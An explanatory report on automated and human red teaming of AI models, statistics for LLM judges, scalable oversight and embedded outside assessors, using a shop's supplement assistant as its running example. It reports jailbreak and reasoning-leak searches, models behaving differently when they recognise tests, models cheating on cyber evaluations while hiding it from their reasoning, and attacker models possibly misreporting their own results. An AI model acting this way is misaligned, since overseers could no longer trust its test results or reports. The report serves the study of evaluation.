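The 48 human strategies in Anthropic's comparison came from a large pool of testers, and a small team is unlikely to match that breadth. If each tester used three of the 48 at random, three testers would cover about eight, and reaching Anvil's 36 would take about 22 testers. Real testers would probably do worse, because people who have read the same posts about jailbreaks tend to start with the same ideas. The shop could get more variety from recruiting a pharmacist, a carer and a customer-service worker than from recruiting three more security specialists.

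People also give up early. In the hardest set of cybersecurity tasks, Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages to get the protected model through one task. A person sending one message a minute would need about 47 hours per task, or about 48 weeks of full-time work for all 41 tasks in the set. Anthropic found that safeguards typically raised the number of messages from the hundreds to the thousands. An increase of that size could stop most human testers but only slow Anvil down, so a human test may make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

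Paying experts does not entirely solve this. Two outside teams spent more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 without finding a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity (a template that works for several tasks with small changes). In the separate contest over biology questions, participants submitted some candidate universal jailbreaks, but the three that Anvil found were more harmful than the participants' best two, both on average and in the worst case.

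Few people want to repeat the same search after every update, either. Anthropic tested successive versions of its reasoning-leak filters in two ways. When it replayed a fixed set of old attacks, the share that got through fell from 31.5 to 0.4 percent, which looks like a nearly complete fix. But Anvil, which could adapt to the new filters, needed only about three times as many requests as before. For Opus 5.5, the number of requests needed for half of Anvil's sessions to produce a substantive leak rose from 2,631 to 9,003. A team that relied on people to find attacks and a machine to replay them would have seen only the first result.

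Anthropic built a library of 79 sessions to speed up repeated searches, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. This cut evaluation time from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions of the filters in the same order. The shop could build a similar library of supplement attacks and rerun it after every change to the assistant, though a library of past successes will favour failure types that somebody has already found.

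Language limits human testers more strictly than patience does. A tester who speaks only English and Spanish cannot test in Hausa, so failures that occur only in Hausa are a type that tester will miss entirely. Hiring more testers helps, but a shop that sells in 30 countries will not employ a red team for each language. A model can write the same supplement questions in all of those languages within minutes, but model judges sometimes change their verdicts when the same reply is translated. It therefore makes sense for a model to write the attacks and for native speakers to read some of the replies, including ones the judge passed.

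People can also miss a harm because it does not affect anyone like them. A team of young, healthy employees may never think to ask whether a supplement is safe during dialysis. A model trained on text about dialysis can list hundreds of conditions and predicaments, most of which no individual tester would think of. Many of its suggestions will be dull, but a pharmacist can cross those out in an hour, and one useful suggestion adds a failure type to the objective. The pharmacist should write their own list before seeing the model's, to avoid imitating it.

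Failures that both sides miss will appear only when the system is in use. For reasoning leaks, Anthropic compared its tests with real traffic and measured how often people who tried to extract the hidden reasoning succeeded. After the improvements, that rate fell from 18.6 to 8.1 percent for Opus 5 and from 33.8 percent to zero for Fable 5.1. Other defences changed over the same period, so Anthropic does not credit the whole fall to Anvil. This check works only for a failure that somebody has named, because software has to recognise the attempts to count them. It would not count the bereaved customer, whose case might instead surface in the shop's complaints or in an order that a warehouse worker thought was odd.

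## How many human labels a pipeline needs, and what they cost

To learn how often the shop's assistant makes medical claims, a pharmacist should label replies drawn at random. To find claims that need fixing, the pharmacist should read the replies most likely to contain one, as in triage. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) likewise distinguishes effort spent estimating a model's performance from effort spent discovering missed failures. A judge helps a great deal with finding failures, but much less with estimating how common they are.

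### Correcting the judge's count

The raw failure rate a judge gives for a model can be wrong even when the judge usually agrees with people. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with people 95 percent of the time can overstate or understate a model's failure rate by up to 5 points. If it overstates one model's rate and understates another's, it can rank them wrongly even when the true rates are almost 10 points apart.

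A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. The expected share of flagged replies is, as before, recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate), where specificity is the share of harmless replies that the judge passes. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 12 percent of replies, with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true failure rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3 percent. Out of 10,000 replies, about 933 are real failures. The judge flags 747 of them, plus 453 false alarms, for a total of 1,200 flags.

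Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to machine judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In one of the paper's examples, where the judge has a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, it takes about 200 human labels to make the interval narrower than 10 percentage points. An interval of about that width may be enough to compare two weak models, but it is too wide to be useful to a shop whose assistant fails 0.5 percent of the time.

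At low failure rates, the result depends heavily on specificity. If the specificity in the first example were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the same 12 percent of flags would imply a true rate of 2.9 percent. If the judge flagged only 4 percent of replies at a specificity of 0.95, the formula would give a negative rate. A negative rate can occur by chance or because the team measured the error rates on the wrong kind of material.

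### Why error rates don't transfer

A judge's error rates are averages over the replies used to measure them, so they can change when a new attack produces different replies. After a switch to role-play, for example, recall might stay at 0.80 while specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90 because the judge mistakes some harmless fiction for advice. If the true failure rate is 4 percent, the judge flags 12.8 percent of replies, and correcting with the old error rates gives 10.4 percent. The attack then appears more than twice as successful as it is, and readers are more likely to trust the figure because it has been corrected.

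The same problem arises when comparing models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges mark two small models' answers to exam questions. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so recall + specificity − 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting the quantity for each model, with its uncertainty, before relying on a corrected comparison.

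Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the failure rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates on real failures and on harmless replies stay the same. The shop could then reuse its old labels after repairing the assistant. But repairs tend to remove the obvious failures first, and the judge may be worse at recognising those that remain.

Measuring recall also requires labelled failures, and if 0.5 percent of replies are failures, a random sample of 1,000 contains about five. The shop could add failures it already knows about, but the result would measure the judge's recall on known kinds of failure.

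### Using the judge to stretch human labels

In prediction-powered inference, the judge scores everything, people label a random sample, and the team adds the average difference between the human and machine scores on that sample to the judge's overall rate. The method doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's error rates.

Suppose the judge scores 10,000 replies, plus another 500 that people also label. The judge flags 12 percent of each group as failures, but people find failures in only 8 percent of the 500. The judge's rate is therefore 4 points too high, and the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 12 − 4 = 8 percent.

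The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance. If *p* is the judge's rate, *h* the human rate, *d* the share of replies on which they disagree, *N* the number of judged replies and *n* the number of human labels, then

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (*d* − (*p* − *h*)²)/*n* ).

In 6 percent of cases the judge flags something that people pass, and in 2 percent it misses something that people flag, so the disagreement rate *d* is 8 percent. The standard error is 1.29 points. The 500 human labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.08 × 0.92 / 500), or 1.21 points. Adding 10,000 machine scores therefore makes the estimate slightly less precise, even though the judge agrees with people 92 percent of the time.

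Under the general test in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025), the judge helps the plain estimator only if its mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the human labels. The gap must be slightly wider once the judge's price is included. For yes-or-no scores, the mean squared error is the disagreement rate. Here the disagreement rate is 0.08 and the variance is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736, so the judge fails the test.

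A tuned version of the method gives the judge only partial weight, λ:

estimate = *h* + λ × (judge's rate on the 10,000 − judge's rate on the 500).

The judge is now used to check whether the 500 are typical. If it flagged 14 percent of the 500 but only 12 percent of the 10,000, the labelled sample would probably contain too many failures. The best weight in this example is 0.45, so the estimate would fall by 0.45 times the 2-point gap, or 0.9 points. The tuned estimate has a standard error of about 1.01 points. Matching that without the judge would take about 725 human labels.

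The table compares the methods on the same data. The error-rate correction uses the 500 labels to estimate recall and specificity.

| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | 1.80 points | About 225 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1.29 points | About 440 |
| Human labels alone | 1.21 points | 500 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 1.01 points | About 725 |

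Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples, plain prediction-powered inference always has a lower variance than the error-rate correction, which explains the order of the two untuned methods. The tuned version is the sensible default when the shop can label a random sample from the run it wants to measure. It also works better with a poor judge, because λ falls towards zero and the estimate then relies mainly on the human labels. It can still be inaccurate. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at about 15 points instead of 4.8.

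A team with very few labels can gain a little more accuracy by accepting some bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a range that is plausible given the labelled sample. This prevents a handful of odd labels from producing an absurd estimate of the judge's recall. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with methods that treat all replies alike. A version that grouped replies by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30 percent compared with the best alternative, roughly the same reduction as 40 percent more labels would give.

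### Rare failures

The number of labels needed to estimate a failure rate to a given relative precision is inversely proportional to that rate. For a standard error one fifth the size of the rate, people need to label about 290 random replies when 8 percent are failures, 5,000 when 0.5 percent are, and 250,000 when 0.01 percent are.

The judge also becomes less useful as failures become rarer, because false alarms make up more of its flags. Even with unlimited machine scores, the tuned method can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. This limit is 2.7 for Llama Guard 3 on the replies that Wan and colleagues labelled, 4.6 percent of which were failures. If the failure rate fell to 0.5 percent and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the limit would be 1.2.

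In the setting studied in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), sampling 2,000 outputs per model typically turns up no failures, but that doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. For the shop, zero failures in 2,000 random replies would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.15 percent, or 1,500 bad replies in a million conversations. The paper instead measures the failure under conditions that make it common and works back to the rare case. This can save many samples, but the estimate then depends on the extrapolation.

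### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed, no matter how many machine scores are added.

In safety testing, the target's accuracy is the share of its replies that are safe, and the judge's accuracy is the share of those replies it labels correctly. The theorem applies when the judge's accuracy is at least 50 percent but no higher than the target's, so the judge makes at least as many errors as the target has failures. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so the multiplier 1 / (1 − ρ²) is at most 2. The proof also assumes yes-or-no scores, labels drawn at random, and an estimator that is right on average. A similar limit applies to graded scores when the team uses tuned prediction-powered inference.

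The next table gives the highest possible multiplier for four cases, calculated from the counts.

| Judge and material | Real failures | Judge's errors | Labels multiplied by at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Wan and colleagues) | 4.6% | 2.2% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Said and Sani) | 72% | 13% | 1.9 |
| The 500-label example | 8% | 8% | 1.5 |
| The shop's 100,000 attempts | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.2 |

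Red teaming meets the theorem's condition when the target is robust. If the target fails once in 200 attempts, the limit applies unless the judge is right more than 99.5 percent of the time. Developers are therefore likely to get the least help from a judge when testing their safest models, for which random labelling is also most expensive.

The condition doesn't hold when the target fails often or the judge's task is easy, such as checking battery claims against a product specification. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with half as many errors as the target has failures could multiply the effective number of human labels by up to four. The gain can still be small, as the Gemini 2.5 Flash row shows. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, yes-or-no judges exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Lee and colleagues found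 that, with the error-rate correction, none of seven judges beat human labels alone on a set of chatbot comparisons, though one did on an easier set.

An attack that learns from its earlier attempts also produces attempts that are not independent. Testers can deal with this by drawing their random sample from the finished log, but the estimate then describes that run and may not apply to the next one.

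The theorem doesn't limit how much a judge helps people find failures. In the shop's run, a random reply has a 0.5 percent chance of being a real failure, while a flagged reply has an 18 percent chance. Labeling flagged replies therefore finds about 37 times as many failures per label as labeling random ones, but the judge makes each label at most 1.2 times as informative about how common failures are.

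### What labels and attacks cost

Published prices for expert safety labels are scarce. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses $5 per human judgment as an example, or $50,000 for 10,000 judgments. Five dollars is in the right range for an expert. At $60 an hour and three minutes per reply, a pharmacist costs $3 per reply, or $6 if two pharmacists read each one. Crowdworkers are cheaper. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues paid most of theirs $1.50 to $1.90 for a whole conversation, but that work did not involve checking drug interactions.

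Even research teams with modest aims need many labels. At three minutes and $5 per label, the 6,642 labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* would take 332 hours and cost about $33,000. The researchers did over a third of the labeling themselves, so much of it took their own time rather than money.

Prize money can understate the cost of human attacks because it leaves out the organisers' work and the time of everyone who won nothing. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, participants produced 265 successful attacks against one defence and 178 against another. The $20,000 prize fund comes to about $45 for each of those 443 successes, and less if the other defences are included. Bug bounties also leave out labour, because they pay only for accepted findings. Outsiders spent 430 hours on one of Anthropic's bounties, which would have cost $21,500 in wages at an assumed $50 an hour.

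Automated campaigns make far more attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack kept 24 candidate prompts and revised them over 30 generations, producing up to 720 candidates per harmful request. With 100 requests and three repeats, that is up to 216,000 candidates for each safeguard. GCG, which adds a string of text to a request, can need 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise one short string. At an assumed $1 per 1,000 queries, those queries would cost $256. Paying people to read the replies, at $5 each, would cost $1.28 million.

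A smaller search can be more effective than a larger one. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried an attacker model that rewrote its own prompts. With one thirtieth of the main attack's budget, it got past the best safeguard 19 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the main attack. The shop should try a different kind of attack before paying for more attempts.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The best split between machine scores and human labels depends on the square root of their relative prices. For plain prediction-powered inference with random labels, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive

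share of replies to label by hand = √( (judge's price / human price) × *e* / (*v* − *e*) ),

where *e* is the judge's mean squared error and *v* the variance of the human labels. In the Llama Guard 3 sample, *e* is about 0.022 and *v* about 0.044, so the second fraction is close to 1. If a machine score costs one cent and a human label $5, people should label about 4.5 percent of the replies. A budget of $5,000 then buys about 21,300 machine scores and 957 human labels. The standard error is 0.49 points, compared with 0.66 for spending everything on 1,000 human labels.

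The machine scores take only $213 of that budget. The number of human labels limits the precision, though their price may tempt teams to buy fewer. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in its experiments, where a stronger model supplied the costly labels at about 16 times the judge's price. The best share for precision was about 17 percent, but the experiments used 5 percent. That cheaper choice still ranked the systems correctly 94 percent of the time, so it was reasonable for a team that only needed a ranking.

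The shop also has to decide which replies people label. Its run of 100,000 attempts produced 2,440 flagged replies, of which 450 are real failures, and there are 50 more real failures among the unflagged replies. The table shows three ways to spend $5,000 on labeling 1,000 replies from this run.

| Replies labelled | Real failures found | What the shop learns about the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | About 5 | Probably between 160 and 1,160 |
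| 1,000 flagged | About 184 | About 450 among the flagged replies, nothing about the rest |
| 300 flagged and 700 passed | About 55 | About 350 to 550 among the flagged replies, and usually at most 420 among the rest |

The third plan has a standard error of 0.10 points. A random sample of the whole run would need about 5,000 labels to match that. The plan beats the factor-of-two limit because the shop uses the judge to choose which replies people read. But the standard error understates the uncertainty. About 70 percent of the time, the 700 passed replies will contain no failures. If they do contain one, it will count as 139 failures in the estimate, because people read only one passed reply in 139. The shop should therefore report the two groups separately.

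Targeted labels can still contribute to an unbiased estimate if the team knows each reply's chance of selection and weights the reply by the inverse of that chance, so that a reply with a one in eight chance counts eight times. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend sampling more often where the judge is likely to be wrong, but every reply must have some chance of selection.

For the mix of replies suggested for triage, the 1,000 labels might be split into up to 200 for flags about stopping medication, 250 for other flags and 550 for passed replies. If people read every medication flag, each one has a weight of one, while the random samples of other flags and passed replies each need their own weight.

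How much the shop should spend on estimating the failure rate depends on what it would do with the estimate. If it would repair the assistant at any rate above 0.1 percent, five failures in a random sample of 1,000 replies are enough to decide, because the low end of the plausible range is 0.16 percent. Any further labels should then go to flagged replies, where the pharmacist will find a real failure in about one of every six.

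## Overseeing the evaluation itself when people cannot check each case

The calculations so far assume that the pharmacist's label is correct. But if a customer who takes four medicines asks the shop's assistant about a herbal capsule, and it replies with three paragraphs about liver enzymes, the pharmacist may not know whether the advice is safe. A log of an agent's work over 30 hours is hard to judge for a different reason, because a person can understand any single line and still not see what the agent did overall.

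Cases like these support an argument against automated evaluation as a whole:

1. Claims that an AI system is safe rest on evaluations.
2. Models run the evaluations and score the results.
3. People check only a sample of the scores.
4. If people cannot judge the cases in the sample, the sample validates nothing.

If all four hold, the only ground for the safety claim is that one model approved of another.

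The first premise is too strong, because developers also learn from complaints, incidents and the security controls around a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on those controls as on the model, for example on whether a company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. These other sources provide more evidence for a safety claim, but even a perfect test of a finished model would leave much of the risk unexamined.

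The second premise is true of most red teaming, but some scores don't need a model to judge them. For example, software can record whether an agent placed an order that nobody requested. The shop can score more of its tests this way by checking what the assistant did instead of how it sounded, though that won't help with tests of advice about liver enzymes.

The third premise is simply true of any large run. Most of the argument's force therefore comes from the fourth.

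### What an unsure reviewer's labels are worth

Let *a* be the probability that the judge scores a reply correctly and *h* the probability that the reviewer does. If their errors are independent, they agree on a share of replies equal to

*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

The table shows how well this agreement separates a good judge from a poor one. The last column gives the number of labels needed to measure the good judge's accuracy, relative to the number needed with a perfect reviewer.

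| Reviewer is right | Agreement with a judge that is right 90% of the time | Agreement with a judge that is right 60% of the time | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 90% | 60% | 1 |
| 90% | 82% | 58% | 2.6 times as many |
| 77% | 72% | 55% | About 8 times |
| 60% | 58% | 52% | About 68 times |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

The fourth premise is therefore exactly true only of a reviewer who is guessing. A reviewer who is right 77 percent of the time can still validate a judge, at about eight times the cost, as long as the team knows the reviewer's accuracy.

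The more dangerous assumption is that the judge and the reviewer make errors independently. If fluent, confident replies fool both of them, the team could report perfect agreement even though both are wrong on the same 40 percent of replies.

### How well people and models judge without an answer key

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured human and machine judgment of which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a question whose answer nobody can look up. A red team makes similar choices when it decides which line of attack is worth another month of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

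Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Afterwards they matched 49 percent of the time, so the discussions did not help overall. Agreement rose only among judgments researchers were strongly confident in, from 59 to 68 percent, and those were fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text.

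For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the label on 77 percent of the 92 remaining pairs. These pairs were chosen for being clear, though, and on an ordinary pair one expert's opinion hardly predicts another's.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60 percent of the pairs. Luck may explain part of this score. Nineteen models took the test, and if each had guessed independently on every pair, the best of them would have reached 60 percent about half the time. Fable 5 did improve from 48 to 60 percent when it could reason for longer, and it improved by the same amount in a second format, which suggests some real ability. But models that did well on other tasks did not reliably do well on this one. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among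 the leading models on general tests of agents, yet both scored near chance.

Two of the models' faults would also matter in a red-team judge. Reversing the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question. A judge with the same bias might pass a medical reply because it answers the customer's question directly.

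Commenters on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web or argue with each other. More time might well raise both figures, but ten minutes is already three times what the shop's triage plan allows per conversation.

### Helping the reviewer

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI work that people cannot fully check themselves. In an evaluation, these methods aim to turn a question the reviewer cannot answer into a smaller one they can.

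**Critique** does this by having a model point out possible errors. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described one such model, CriticGPT, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They had people insert bugs into code and describe them, and trained the model to find them. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63 percent of the time, and the model caught more bugs than the reviewers did. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

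For the shop, a critic could quote the sentence that recommends the capsule and name the medicine it might interact with. The pharmacist would then have one fact to look up instead of three paragraphs to assess. But if the critic mentions an interaction and misses a dangerous dose, the pharmacist may miss the dose too, because a list of errors draws attention to what is on it. Somebody should therefore read part of the sample without the critic's notes.

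**Debate** adds a second model to argue for a different answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. Two copies of a model that had the story argued for different answers and could quote passages from it. The people chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without any help. When another model replaced the people, debate raised its accuracy from 48 to 76 percent.

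Debate probably helped largely because the debaters could quote the story. A debater can't easily defend a false answer when the opponent can quote the line that refutes it. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate did better than asking the judging model directly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks. The shop could reasonably use debate to decide whether a reply contradicts a drug's official leaflet. It has less reason to expect debate to settle whether "calming" is a medical claim, because no passage answers that question.

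**Sandwiching** is a way to test such helpers before relying on them. Researchers choose questions that experts can answer and participants can't, and a model whose ability falls between the two. The participants answer with the model's help, and the researchers compare their answers with the experts' to see whether it helped. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better on difficult exam questions than either the assistant alone or people without it.

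The design can also compare different kinds of help for judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) again used stories that the judges could not read, with advisers who had read them. Judges were right 84 percent of the time when they heard two advisers debate, and 74 percent of the time when they heard one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. An automated critic with a hidden fault is more like the single adviser, which is a reason to ask for the case against each verdict as well as the case for it.

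The shop could run a small sandwiching experiment in a day or two. Two pharmacists would settle the labels for 200 replies, and employees without medical training would then label the same replies with and without a critic. If the critic brings the employees' labels close to the pharmacists', the shop has reason to use it on similar replies. It has less reason to trust the critic on the question about four medicines and liver enzymes, because the pharmacists could not settle that one. Every sandwiching experiment has this limitation, because it has to test the helper on questions with known answers even though the helper is meant for questions without them.

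### Who judges the judge?

A critic is another model that can be wrong, so it needs checking too, as would any model added to check it. The practitioners who examined Park and colleagues' shopping audits already regarded the auditing agents as systems to maintain and evaluate.

Each extra level helps less if the models make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues measured this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure resembles Cohen's kappa, but it allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree just by being right. For two models with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ on questions with *k* options, the agreement expected from independent errors is

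*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1).

Two models that are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions should give the same answer 65 percent of the time if their errors are independent. If they agree 85 percent of the time, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57, where 0 means independent errors. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to every option, so it also captures near misses.

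The researchers found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy, and that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. A developer that tests its new model with a judge from the same family therefore risks an overly favorable result, and using another company's judge may help less as models improve. Agreement among judges also becomes weaker evidence that a verdict is correct, because they can all make the same mistake.

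Errors can also come from outside the chain of judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites one experiment in which starting a reply with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 percent, and another in which attacks made judges pass every harmful output as safe. If an attacker or target learns such a trick, a second judge sensitive to the same wording will confirm the first judge's mistake.

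Using a weaker but trusted model to oversee a stronger one avoids some of these problems, but the weaker model may be deceived. Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in four games in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent on a chess-style scale won 52 percent of debates but only about 10 percent of contests over backdoors hidden in code. The games are simple, but the gap between these results suggests that a developer should test its overseer on the kind of deception it fears, because success in debate is weak evidence that an overseer can find a backdoor.

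A team can stop the regress of models checking models by using cases whose answers did not come from a model. The shop can draw these from product specifications, planted failures, replies that two pharmacists judged separately and, later, customers' complaints. None of them covers everything. But if the judge, the critic and the critic's checker all approve a planted failure, the shop learns that adding a fourth model is unlikely to help. When no such answers exist for a kind of harm, such as the long-term effects of an unusual drug combination, the shop should report that it could not measure the assistant's safety there. It could also forbid the assistant to answer questions about it.

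### When the target recognises the test

Even correct labels can give the wrong failure rate if the target behaves differently because it suspects a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Suppose the shop's assistant makes a dangerous claim in 1 percent of real conversations. It recognises 80 percent of the test conversations as tests, and makes such a claim in only 0.1 percent of those. The measured failure rate would be 0.28 percent, less than a third of the real one. The pharmacist could label every transcript correctly without noticing anything wrong.

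Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A model that recognises a test when asked does not necessarily act on that suspicion unprompted, but other work suggests that some do.

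In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 not to act covertly, for example by hiding relevant information. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent across a set of tests. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and when the researchers increased this awareness, it acted covertly less often. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests. Apollo's later announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), lists further joint work on how awareness of evaluation and oversight changes what models do.

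A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, that suspicion gave models a reason to carry on. A harmful action in a test may therefore overstate the risk if the model would have stopped for a real person, though some models in those incidents did not. A developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave worse, or always better, in real use than in tests.

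To check how closely its tests resemble real use, the shop could mix test conversations with real ones, remove personal details and ask both people and a model to sort them. If they can easily tell which are tests, the assistant probably can too. The shop could then change whatever made the tests recognizable, perhaps a customer who explains her symptoms in perfect paragraphs. Replaying real conversations up to the risky question would also help. The shop should still compare the failure rate in the test with the rate in a labelled sample of real conversations, because the assistant might detect a clue that both the people and the sorting model missed.

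### Reading the model's reasoning

Reviewers of long agent tests have often relied on the target's written reasoning to understand why it acted. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* shows that this reasoning can be incomplete. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, every model examined sometimes tried to reach the goal by a forbidden or out-of-scope route, such as searching the internet for the solution. Models often did not mention the forbidden action in their reasoning. When the researchers asked about it afterwards, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

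AISI used another model as a monitor to find the attempts, and tested the monitor against cases that people had identified by hand. It treats the results as a minimum because the monitor may miss some attempts. People also review transcripts for its published capability results, and AISI knows of no model that has cheated without being caught. It acknowledges that this assurance is limited, because nobody can count the cheating that both the people and the monitor missed.

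The problem would be more serious if the cheating model were running the evaluation. AISI studied models taking tests, but an attacker model rewarded for each success has a similar incentive to find a shortcut. It could fill the log with false successes, or report that it had tried 10,000 attacks when it had tried 40. Counting the requests that reached the target is a more reliable check than reading the attacker's summary.

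These methods may become less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports AISI's finding that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI had described in May how this might happen. A team should therefore revalidate its monitor for each new target, and shouldn't assume that a system is behaving well because its reasoning shows nothing suspicious.

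### Outside assessors inside the company

People who review a pipeline's outputs see only what the pipeline sends them. They can't tell whether the developer left out some logs, dropped an objective after a bad result or trained the target on the test questions. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside organisations look for such problems from within.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic described an arrangement that gives a team from METR access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

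In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
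| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions, and results about internal-only models stay private |

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). Unlike a reviewer with a queue of flagged conversations, they can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the documents that argue for a model's safety, and they can run some of their own tests. They could, for instance, compare a claim in the safety documents with the transcripts behind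 it and ask why the test had left something out.

The pilot's terms limit it, because OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, which removes one reason to please the company, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than he had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do.

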